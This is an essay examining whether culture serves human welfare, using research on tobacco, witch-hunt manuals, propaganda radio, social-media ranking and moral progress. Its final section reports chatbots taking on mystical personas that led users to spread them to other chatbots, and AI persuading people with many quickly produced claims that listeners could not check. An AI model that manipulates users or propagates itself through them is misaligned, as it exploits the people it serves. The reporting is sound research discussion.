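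Buyers also don't have to pass the product on themselves. A mother who bound her daughter's feet passed on the custom, but a cigarette company keeps the recipe and needs only enough customers to pay for making more. Smoking kills about half of those who never quit, usually after decades of purchases. A 1984 memo at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds called younger adults "the only source of replacement smokers". Kulveit's floor on harm gives smokers very little protection, because advertising can attract new customers as the old ones die.

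However, it is easier to hold a company responsible for a product than to hold anyone responsible for a custom. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. Tobacco companies attacked the science, but governments eventually taxed cigarettes, restricted advertising and banned smoking indoors, and American states sued the companies. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42 percent in 1965 to about 11 percent in 2023. Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated that tobacco control had prevented 8 million early deaths in the United States by 2012, although smoking had caused nearly 18 million over the same period.

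Corrections can work faster when governments change what is profitable. Norway removed all its slot machines in 2007, and calls to its gambling helpline fell. In 2016 Britain announced a tax on soft drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml. By early 2019, the share of drinks above that limit had fallen from about half to 15 percent, mostly because makers changed their recipes. Competition, which had pushed makers to add sugar, now pushed them to stay just under the limit. A similar rule for ultra-processed food would have to target the property that makes people overeat. If it targeted additives but the real causes were density and texture, companies could remove the additives and sell food that people overeat just as much.

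## Did printing, radio and social media make harmful ideas spread further?

A cigarette company can replace the customers it loses by advertising to strangers in newspapers, on posters and in broadcasts. In 1400 people had none of these, and passed on most ideas by talking, preaching or copying by hand. Later media made ideas easier to pass on and changed who decided which ideas most people came across.

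| Medium | Cost | Reach | Accuracy | Who or what selects the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten book | weeks of a scribe's work per copy | few readers | errors build up with each copy | whoever pays the scribe |
| Printed book | about a third of the earlier price by 1500 | readers, mostly in towns | the same text throughout an edition | printers, who guess what will sell |
| Radio | almost nothing per extra listener | everyone in range, including people who can't read | every listener hears the same words | whoever controls the transmitter |
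| Ranked feed | free to post and to read | anyone with a phone | one tap passes on an exact copy | software that predicts what each user will respond to |

A cheaper medium can spread a bookkeeping manual as easily as a witch-hunting manual. To find out whether a medium spread harm, researchers look for places that got it earlier, or got a better signal, for reasons unrelated to what happened there later.

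### The *Hammer of Witches* in print

If Levack was right that inquisitors took their questions from manuals, witch trials should have followed the arrival of new manuals. In 2024 the sociologists Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao tested this with data on 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, which covered much of Central Europe. About a quarter of the cities held at least one witch trial. For each year from 1400 to 1650, the researchers counted both the editions of Kramer's *Hammer of Witches* (in Latin, *Malleus Maleficarum*) from the previous ten years and the people tried for witchcraft elsewhere. They estimated how both counts affected a city's odds of holding its first trial, allowing for weather, religious wars, trade links and form of government.

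Kramer's book had 28 editions, at a time when most books had only one. When the number of recent editions rose from one to nearly three, the odds of a city's first witch trial rose by about 30 percent. For a typical city, this would raise the yearly chance from roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1.3 in 1,000. Trials in other cities also raised the odds, but only if those cities were nearby. Cities with links to the main trading centres were much more likely to begin holding trials. The researchers suggest that magistrates who had read about the new theory of witchcraft often waited until a neighbouring city had acted on it, because trials were expensive and risky.

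The evidence that neighbouring cities influenced trials is stronger than the evidence that the book did. The researchers measured the book's influence by the number of recent editions, which was the same for every city in a given year, so anything else that changed in those decades could have produced the same pattern. If the book caused trials, cities near its printers should also have started them sooner, but they didn't. The researchers reply that a book's contents stay the same however far it travels. But distance could still have made the book harder to get, because books were heavy and fragile, and carrying one about 360 km could add 20 percent to its price.

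Printers may also have reissued the book because people already wanted to hunt witches. The researchers doubt this, since only five of the nine cities that printed it held trials, but printers also sold to customers elsewhere. There seem to have been no new editions between 1520 and 1574, yet the courts at Wiesensteig executed 62 people during that time. Printing probably helped witch-hunting spread, but the study can't establish by how much. It also leaves out villages. Hofhuis and Boudry's theory implies that one hunt with a hundred suspects had more imitators than a hundred trials of one suspect each. The study can't test this, because it measures other cities' influence by the total number of people they had tried.

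### What else the presses printed

Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, found that European cities that had a press before 1500 grew about 60 percent faster over the next century than similar cities without one, though they had grown no faster before. Printers might still have chosen cities that were about to prosper, so he also used distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg had set up the first press, to help predict when cities got one, and the result held up. Cities nearer Mainz tended to get presses earlier because the few people who knew how to cast type carried the craft outward from there, but distance from Mainz does not predict how fast a city had been growing.

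Merchants' sons learned from printed textbooks how to convert currencies and work out interest. Most of the extra growth was in ports, where these skills were especially useful. Poor people sometimes gained too. Thomas Platter wandered Europe penniless before starting school at 18. He worked as a rope maker to pay for his books and later became a professor and printer.

City growth is an awkward measure of welfare, though, because more people died in these cities than were born there, and they grew only because migrants kept arriving. The migrants presumably expected a better life, and many may have earned more, but city life endangered their health. Printing also helped spread the religious quarrels behind several wars. Dittmar suggests these wars may have offset some of the gains. Between 1500 and 1800, German cities with early presses grew more slowly than other German cities.

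### German radio before and after Hitler

Radio made it much easier for one organisation to decide what a whole country heard. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with and without access to radio. While the democratic government was broadcasting news favourable to itself, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could receive it. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, radio stations began to campaign for his party, and by the election on 5 March, Nazi support was growing faster in areas with radio access.

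The network and its audience had hardly changed in those five weeks, so this is very good evidence that it mattered who controlled the radio. The Nazis were also beating and arresting their opponents by then, but they did so in areas without radio too, so the violence alone doesn't explain the difference.

Adena and colleagues found that once the Nazis controlled the radio, their broadcasts led more people to join the party and to denounce Jews to the authorities. But the anti-Semitic propaganda worked best where anti-Semitism had long been common, and it backfired where anti-Semitism had been rare. This supports Mercier's view that propaganda mostly fails with people who aren't already inclined to agree, though it also shows how much harm propaganda can do among those who are.

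### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994 Hutu extremists took over Rwanda's government and organised the murder of at least half a million people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which their allies had founded the year before, called Tutsi cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them.

Rwanda's hills block radio signals haphazardly, so one village could receive RTLM, a station that called for genocide, while a similar village nearby couldn't. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared estimated reception with the number of people later prosecuted for violence in each village. He attributed about 51,000 of some 509,000 prosecutions, or 10 percent, to RTLM. Reception of another station, which didn't call for genocide, had no such effect. Militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbours could hear RTLM. He estimated that the station drew about 6,000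 people into militia violence directly and about 16,000 through this effect on neighbouring villages.

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Straus argues that radio mattered much less than most people believe. In 2002 he surveyed 210 men in prison who had confessed to taking part in the genocide. About 85 percent of those who answered said that radio had not led them to join the attacks, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most had joined after an official, a local leader or a group of violent men asked them to in person. Most of the killing also took place before mid-May 1994, and the most extreme surviving broadcasts came later.

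The evidence from the transcripts is weak, because only four of the surviving ones definitely date from the weeks of heaviest killing. Broadcasts from that time may have been worse than they appear. The survey is more persuasive, because a confessed killer who wanted an excuse could easily have blamed the radio.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. If 85 percent said radio did not lead them to take part, 15 percent said it did, close to Yanagizawa-Drott's 10 percent. A broadcast that emboldened a few local leaders, who then went door to door in the next village, would also explain why most recruits remembered a visitor and not the radio. Straus thinks RTLM helped extremists coordinate and showed people who was in charge. He maintained his conclusion in a later version of his argument, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

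The estimate of 10 percent is still uncertain. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that it relies on where people could have heard the station, not on whether they listened. When he used Yanagizawa-Drott's model to predict violence in villages left out of the calculation, including radio reception did not improve the predictions. A small effect can be real without improving predictions, but this is a good reason not to treat 51,000 as a precise figure.

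Radio could also help repair relations between Hutu and Tutsi. Elizabeth Levy Paluck's *Reducing intergroup prejudice and conflict using the media* (2009) describes a year-long experiment in which some Rwandan communities listened to a radio drama about reconciliation and others to one about health. The reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it changed what they thought other people accepted and made them more willing to disagree openly and to cooperate. RTLM may have worked in a similar way, by convincing listeners that nobody would punish them for killing their neighbours, even if it didn't make them hate those neighbours.

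### Giving up Facebook

On social media, anyone can broadcast to many people, as a radio station does. The economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues tested how Facebook affects its users by paying people to deactivate it for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. Those who left gained about an hour a day, saw more of their friends and family, knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. They also became slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 past about four others.

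Participants had to be willing to leave Facebook for about $100 or less, so the experiment excluded the people who valued it most. In 2020 a larger team repeated the experiment with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users. Leaving for six weeks had almost no effect on political polarisation, and the gains in mood were smaller, at 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared students' answers to health surveys at colleges that had it with answers at colleges that didn't yet. Students' mental health got worse by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, apparently because they compared themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook was then mostly a directory of profiles and didn't add its news feed until September 2006,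 so this harm didn't depend on a ranking algorithm.

### What ranking adds

A ranked feed orders posts by how likely each user is to respond to them. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in 2021, a formula Facebook introduced in 2018 gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction such as anger, and thirty for a substantial comment. Suppose a careful post about a town's budget gets 100 likes and two substantial comments, for 160 points. A post accusing the mayor of theft gets only 20 likes, but it also gets ten angry reactions and ten substantial comments, so it ranks higher, with 370 points.

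Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) checked whether users wanted what such a system chose for them. They asked about 800 Twitter users to rate posts from their ranked feed and posts they would have seen in a chronological feed. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. As with the sugary drinks, people's responses were a poor guide to what they would choose on reflection.

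It is less clear that ranking changes people's opinions. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. But they also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes hardly changed. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds didn't change attitudes either. Critics later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the ordinary algorithm may have shown users more misinformation than the one tested.

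Newer experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. During the 2024 election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for about ten days. People who saw fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms felt about two points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 users to a ranked or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the ranked feed became somewhat more conservative on several issues, but those who switched away from it didn't become less conservative. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after they switched.

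This may partly explain the results from 2020, because that experiment switched the ranking off only for people who had already used it for years. An experiment on individual users also can't measure what happens when everyone who writes for the platform adapts to the ranking. In a Facebook document from 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new formula had led it to make 80 percent of its posts negative, up from half. The party had an obvious reason to blame Facebook, but if it was right, the formula would have made politics angrier even for people who never used the site.

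### Users who wish the platform didn't exist

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The average was $59. But users would pay an average of $28 to have other students at their university deactivate it along with them. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. On average, users would rather that nobody had TikTok, although the first figure alone would suggest it was worth $59 to each of them.

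This resembles the harmful conventions that Mackie described, since a student who quits while others stay misses the jokes and invitations, and a warning about the app doesn't change that. Social media is much easier to escape than footbinding, because people can close an account and reopen it. The study covers only students and a single month, and other users may value the platforms more. But it is good evidence that a product's popularity can be a poor guide to whether its users are better off.

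### The medium, its owner or the delay?

Sometimes the medium itself did harm, as Facebook did when it reached colleges, even without a ranked feed. With radio, who owned the station seems to have mattered more. German radio held back the Nazis before they took power and helped them afterwards. In Rwanda, one station broadcast calls to murder, while another broadcast a drama promoting reconciliation.

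No single owner controlled printing, and the harm depended on how local courts used what they read. Independence did not in itself protect a city, though one might expect cities with their own legal experts to have resisted the manuals. Cities in the Hanseatic League, a network of trading towns, had 82 percent lower odds of a first witch trial than others, but cities that governed themselves directly under the emperor had nearly six times the odds of those that didn't.

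Social media has done some of its harm because institutions take time to adapt. In March 2026, more than twenty years after Facebook's launch, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. The case concerned features such as endless scrolling, because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post. Both companies dispute the verdict. In the same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. The experiments are better evidence about the average user than a jury's decision about what probably happened to one woman, and the average harm they measured is small.

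Delay explains much less about Germany and Rwanda, where the government itself was spreading the propaganda and already controlled the institutions that might otherwise have corrected it.

Ranking lets a company select content for each person and adjust the selection within hours, whereas a printer had to guess what would sell and wait months to find out. The ranking formula can promote an angry post without anyone at the company wanting people to be angry. But the company sets the formula and can change it quickly. In September 2020 Facebook stopped giving any weight to angry reactions. According to its own data scientists, users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and used the site as much as before.

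## Does long-run progress show that culture tracks human interests?

Chinese families stopped binding their daughters' feet, surgeons stopped tying off chest arteries, and Facebook eventually stopped rewarding angry reactions. A list of harmful customs leaves out these corrections, as well as how much most people's lives improved over the same centuries. An optimist can argue that gains this large would be a strange coincidence if culture didn't track human interests.

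Global life expectancy was 73.3 years in 2024, according to UN figures in Longevity Alliance's *Global life expectancy is rising once again* (2024). A separate study, reported in Daily Sabah's *Global life expectancy returns to pre-Covid levels, new research shows*, found that it had risen by more than 20 years since 1950. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) estimates that 4.9 million children died before the age of five in 2024, about one for every 27 births. The under-five death rate has fallen by over 60 percent since 1990, according to IGME's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026). Mahler's *Extreme Poverty* (2026) defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3 a day.

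| Measure | Early estimate | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | about 29 years (1800) | 73.3 years |
| Children who die before five | about 43% (1800) | about 4% |
| Adults who can read | about 12% (1820) | nearly 90% |
| People in extreme poverty | about 60% (1950) | about 10% |

The early figures are rough, but no plausible error in them would make the gains disappear.

Suppose culture had no tendency to help or harm people, so that each of these four measures had an even chance of improving. If the measures were independent, all four would improve by luck only once in 16 tries, and gains this large would be much rarer. But they aren't independent, and if rising incomes drove all of them, they would improve together half the time. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston estimated that income explained at most a quarter of the rise in life expectancy between the 1930s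 and the 1960s, and he attributed most of the rest to medicine and public health. So the gains had at least two causes, which makes luck a poor explanation. We still don't know whether culture generally serves people or whether a few recent inventions did.

### Ten thousand years of farming

If culture generally served people's welfare, earlier advances should have benefited them too. Farming, which began about 12,000 years ago, raised biological fitness because farmers had children at shorter intervals. But according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, most studies since the 1980s have found that people became shorter when they took up farming, though in a few places they didn't. Early farmers ate a narrower range of food, went hungry when a harvest failed and caught more infections in settled villages.

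Shorter people are not always less healthy, because height also depends on genes. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to estimate how tall people's genes would have made them, and found a sharp drop between Europe's foragers and its first farmers. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues accounted for genetic differences by studying both the bones and the DNA of 167 prehistoric Europeans. Compared with the earlier foragers, the early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than expected from their genes. When the researchers also adjusted for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm, which could be due to chance. Signs of disease in bones are also ambiguous, since a child who dies quickly of an infection has no marks of it on the skeleton, while one who survives may have them for life.

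The case that farming damaged health is therefore weaker than popular accounts suggest, but there is no sign of the improvement that the optimist needs. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* and describe a recovery that took 6,000 years. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that early farmers around the central Mediterranean may have diverted energy from growth to having children. If so, farming raised fitness but did some harm to health. That would be the opposite of the Italian case, in which small families lowered women's fitness but were probably welcome.

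Later improvements in farming mostly fed more people instead of feeding people better. Suppose 100 families share a yearly harvest of 1,000 sacks of grain, just enough to keep their numbers steady. A better plough raises the harvest to 1,200 sacks. Each family now gets 12 sacks instead of 10, and more of its children survive. If the village grows by an average of 0.2 percent a year, it has 120 families after about 90 years, and each family is back to 10 sacks.

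The economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor (2011) found this pattern in data for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Places with better land and technology had denser populations, but their people were not noticeably richer. There were exceptions, such as England, and later Britain, where Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that income per head more than doubled between 1270 and 1800.

Early states probably made life worse for many of their subjects. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that these states grew up around cereals because a tax collector can see when wheat is ripe and how much of it there is. He also thought they depended on taking captives and on stopping their own people from running away. The evidence for the earliest states is patchy, but slavery was common in the ancient states we know best.

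The Population Reference Bureau roughly estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, more than four-fifths of them before 1850. Most people who ever learned a culture therefore missed nearly all of the gains in the table. Earlier centuries did contribute to those gains, since vaccines needed glass, writing and arithmetic first, but the people who endured the hardships of those centuries did not live to see the later gains.

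### Three theories of moral progress

The optimist can also point to rights. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people first cared about relatives and about neighbours who might return a favour, and that reasoning then extended their concern to others. A hunter who wants a larger share of the meat has to give the others a reason they could accept, and "because it's mine" isn't one. Once people are used to giving such reasons, someone can ask why a stranger's hunger should count for less. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because it can take people further than they meant to go.

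*A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) goes further and argues that people are slowly discovering moral truths. Over centuries, attitudes to war, torture, slavery, empire and votes for women have all moved in the same direction in nearly every country. Local events can explain each change. Abraham Lincoln, for example, freed most American slaves partly to win a war. But Huemer thinks it would be too great a coincidence for so many unrelated events to have pushed attitudes the same way. On his account, a few people in each generation see slightly past the prejudices around them, and the next generation starts from there. John Locke, for instance, defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists, and later reformers extended it.

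In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people extend moral concern to outsiders mainly when they feel safe. In our evolutionary past, strangers could bring disease and raids as well as trade, so it made sense to be hostile when danger was high and open when it was low. On this theory, a propagandist can reverse this concern by making people feel threatened, as the radio station RTLM tried to do in Rwanda.

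Huemer considers a similar idea, that wealth and security bring out liberal values. He objects that aristocrats of the past were wealthy and secure, yet oppressed everyone else. Buchanan and Powell could answer that these aristocrats had to fear rivals and rebellions, and lived off the people they oppressed.

### Why did slavery end?

In 1750 slavery was legal across most of the world, and today it is illegal in every country. Self-interest doesn't explain this change well. Seymour Drescher showed that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it in 1807, contrary to the historian Eric Williams's 1944 argument that Britain turned against slavery once its sugar colonies were in decline. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that Britain's campaign to suppress other countries' slave trading cost it nearly 2 percent of national income a year for sixty years, and that about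 5,000 Britons died in the effort.

Moral argument clearly mattered. About 400,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, and most of them had never seen a plantation. But Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop, had condemned slave-owning in the fourth century, and the argument made little difference for the next 1,400 years. Greater safety may help explain why Britons were able to care about distant strangers, but they did not suddenly become safer in the 1780s, when the campaign took off.

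Revolts by enslaved people also forced governments to act on slavery. A revolt that began in 1791 ended slavery in Haiti, and as many as 60,000 people revolted in Jamaica at Christmas 1831. Parliament passed its abolition act in 1833, a year after a reform had given more men the vote. It paid £20 million in compensation to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

Abolition then spread partly by force. In 1850, British warships attacked slave ships in Brazilian harbours, and Brazil soon began to enforce a ban on the trade. The countries Huemer counts therefore weren't reaching their conclusions independently, so their agreement is less of a coincidence than it looks. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, agrees that the world seems to have shifted towards liberal values, but argues that this shift is easier to explain without moral truths that hold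 whatever anyone thinks.

Attitudes to slavery have at times moved the other way, though Huemer also finds it difficult to think of an issue on which this has happened. Slavery had largely died out in north-western Europe by 1500, and Europeans then built a vast slave system in the Americas. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802. In the twentieth century, educated American reformers promoted laws under which doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them without their consent. Huemer's theory is about the very long run, so reversals don't necessarily refute it, but the growth of Atlantic slavery was a reversal that lasted three centuries.

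### Judging the past by our own values

People who compare earlier societies with their own will find that history has been moving towards their values, because their society taught them those values. Each society may do better when judged by the wants it teaches, as with bound and unbound feet. A devout villager of 1300 might regard a rich country with empty churches as a catastrophe.

Huemer replies that we also learn the age of the Earth from our culture and rightly trust it. He argues that we can trust a culture's beliefs if it has a reliable way of reaching them, and he thinks moral reformers provide one because they tend to be more rational than their opponents. But the campaigners for sterilisation also thought of themselves as rational. The comparison with geology is weak because geologists can date rocks in several independent ways, whatever their teachers believed, while reformers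 can check their views only against their moral intuitions, and Hanson's worry about cultural drift applies to those intuitions.

Slavery can be condemned without relying on modern values. Enslaved people ran away and rebelled in ancient Rome as well as in Jamaica, and deaths generally outnumbered births on Caribbean sugar plantations. Ending slavery was a gain by the standards of health and survival, whatever slaveholders had learned to think, and so were ending torture and reducing infant deaths. The claim of progress is much less certain where the people we think we rescued did not object at the time.

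Farmed animals are a serious exception to the expanding circle, which Singer thought should include every creature that can suffer. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Most are chickens, which breeders have selected so heavily for growth that at eight weeks old, a typical meat chicken in 2005 weighed over four times as much as one in 1957. This suggests that argument achieves much less when the victims can't rebel, petition or vote. It doesn't show that culture fails human beings, many of whom enjoy cheap meat.

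### Has violence declined?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that people have become much less violent over the centuries. His best evidence is the decline in murder. Huemer puts the European murder rate at about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 and about 3 today. Huemer also cites estimates that killings made up 10 to 30 percent of deaths in small societies without states, but these estimates are based on a few archaeological sites and living peoples, which may not be typical.

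War is harder to judge, because a few enormous wars account for so many of the deaths. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Those that killed at least 5 million came 93 years apart on average. If such wars begin at random, there is about a 52 percent chance of going sixty years without one, so a gap of that length is no evidence of a change in how often they occur.

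Pinker scales old wars up to today's population because an individual's risk depends on population size. This shortens the average gap to 35 years, so sixty quiet years would happen by chance about 18 percent of the time, which is still too often to prove much. Cirillo and Taleb object that scaling could make a war with more victims look like an improvement. But the risk to each person seems more relevant to whether a culture serves its members.

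Other researchers disagree about the "long peace" after 1945. van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, cites studies on both sides and notes that the idea can seem Eurocentric. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of prediction methods, sides with the sceptics. *Pi-Change* (2026) found breaks in the record of battle deaths at 1913 and 1946, and interprets the second as support for a long peace. Its method was set to favour dates near the start of each world war, but an earlier analysis without this assumption found the same main breaks. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) still treats the question as open, and looks for a turning point in both battle deaths and how often books used the term "anti-war".

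Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946, and about 244,600 deaths from organised violence. That is about 3 deaths per 100,000 people, or roughly half the number of murders in a typical recent year. The fall in European murder looks real, but nobody can yet say whether the risk of a catastrophic war has fallen, and science has made the worst possible war far more destructive.

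### What produced the gains

Recent generations had better ways of finding out whether a practice worked. Doctors had bled patients for more than two thousand years before the French physician Pierre Louis compared the records of pneumonia patients in the 1830s and found that bleeding did them little good. Comparing many patients let people detect harms that no one could see in a single case, and it also helped them recognise what worked. Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century, and vaccination had eliminated it by 1980.

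Markets helped where people could judge what they were getting. In 1978, 18 families in the Chinese village of Xiaogang secretly agreed to divide the collective's land and farm it separately. The government later allowed this across the country, and the economist Justin Lin attributed almost half of the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984 to the change. From 1990 to 2026, the number of people in extreme poverty fell from about 2.3 billion to 811 million, and the World Bank credits economic growth in East and South Asia with much of this. Unlike in the village with the new plough, extra people did not use up the extra output, because birth rates fell.

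Votes gave politicians a reason to care about people they might otherwise have ignored. Grant Miller found that child deaths fell by 8 to 15 percent after American states let women vote, apparently because legislators then spent more on public health. Free criticism gives politicians a similar reason to care. Sen argued that famines don't happen in working democracies with a free press. In China between 1959 and 1961, officials reported inflated harvest figures that no newspaper could contradict, the state took grain from hungry villages, and tens of millions of people died.

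People also did better when they could leave. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans and made workers scarce. English lords tried to cap wages by law, but labourers moved to masters who paid more, and wages rose steeply. In much of Eastern Europe, lords later tied peasants to the land, and the peasants lost that bargaining power. The same happens in marriage. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that after American states allowed one spouse to end a marriage without the other's consent, suicides among women fell by 8 to 16 percent and domestic violence by about 30 percent. Many of the women who benefited may never have divorced, since a husband whose wife can leave has a reason to treat her better.

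All of these arrangements make a practice's survival depend more on how it affects the people who live with it, but none is reliable alone. Smokers bought cigarettes for decades without knowing the risk, voters have supported segregation, and a family that rejected footbinding could not change what other families expected of a bride.

### Can people lose these institutions?

People learn from one another how to run a fair trial of a drug or accept defeat in an election, so these institutions are themselves part of culture. Culture did eventually produce its own remedy, but only after some ten thousand years in which most people gained little. We can't tell from one such success, much of which spread from a few countries, whether culture tends to produce these institutions or happened to do so once. Societies can also lose them, as when the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021 and within weeks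 shut most teenage girls out of school.

Progress has also slowed. According to WHO, the decline in child mortality has been more than 60 percent slower since 2015 than before. *The World Is Developing at Its Slowest Pace in 75 Years*, by Mahler, Serajuddin and colleagues, bases the conclusion in its title on six measures of development. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds that the share of people in extreme poverty has not changed since 2019.

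Mahler projects that extreme poverty will rise from about 10 percent to about 15 percent by 2050 if countries continue on their current paths, partly because populations are growing fastest where poverty is highest. He also lists 43 countries that are not on course to bring extreme poverty down to 10 percent by then, and 33 of them suffer from war, serious corruption or poor economic management. The problem in those countries is more that nobody can stop the government from doing these things than that people hold harmful beliefs.

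Around 2000, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, doubted that HIV causes AIDS, and his government held back drugs that other countries were using. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimate that more than 330,000 people died because of the delay. Campaigners sued, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to provide a drug that helps stop mothers from passing the virus to their babies. The government began a wider treatment programme in 2004, while Mbeki was still president.

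## Does AI bring a new misalignment or strengthen an old one?

South Africa's government changed its policy on AIDS drugs because campaigners sued it and judges ruled against it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture has also depended on people in a more basic way, because people had to think of each idea, prefer it to the alternatives and pass it on. An idea that helped these people prosper therefore gained more carriers than one that ruined them. Printing and radio carried ideas further, but people still wrote the books, chose the programmes and decided what to repeat. They argue that AI is the first technology that could replace people in all these roles. One program could write fifty versions of a sermon, a second could pick the most stirring, and a third could read it and act on it.

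This argument makes two claims that need separate evidence. AI could intensify what culture already did by making propaganda and addictive products faster and better targeted. It could also do something new by letting ideas spread and change without any human holding them.

### A virus with another host

In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit compares AI's effect on culture to a virus jumping species. Rabies kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms and almost never passes between people, but it persists because it lives mainly in dogs and wild animals. Kulveit argues that as long as ideas needed human minds, a belief that destroyed its believers, like the Xhosa prophecy, also destroyed its means of spreading. An idea that spread mainly among AI systems would not face this limit, and he thinks it could be "arbitrarily bad for humans".

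He doesn't expect many people to destroy themselves as the Xhosa did. He thinks it's more likely that some ideas will persuade people to spend money and effort on AI systems, which then spread those ideas further. In the discussion below his essay, he suggests candidates such as the beliefs that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and that people should connect themselves to machines that keep them permanently happy.

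Kulveit's early example is harmless. In May 2024, Google's AI advised people to add glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, repeating an 11-year-old joke from Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited her article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. Kulveit says people would not have settled on this recipe on their own. But people wrote both the joke and the article, and there is no sign that many people started using the recipe.

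In 2025 the writer Adele Lopez described a more worrying case, in which chatbots, mostly versions of ChatGPT, took on mystical personas in long conversations and talked about spirals and awakening. With the chatbots' encouragement, users posted texts online meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. The personas resemble the fluke that drives an ant up a blade of grass, since they apparently spread by changing what their users do. Lopez found her cases by looking for them, so we don't know how common they are. To meet Millikan's challenge, someone would also have to show that the personas became more common because they recruited users this way.

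### How much more persuasive is AI?

The best evidence that AI strengthens an old misalignment comes from persuasion trials. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for the policy, and rated it again. The table compares these participants with people who chatted about something other than politics.

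| Who argued for the policy | Rise in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best from a tournament of 1,154 amateurs | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They did about one point better with coaching, which could be chance.

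The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner's claims were false.

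This challenges Mercier's view that people are good at screening what they hear, but he could point to the follow-up. When the team contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and that remaining effect could be due to chance.

The team also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

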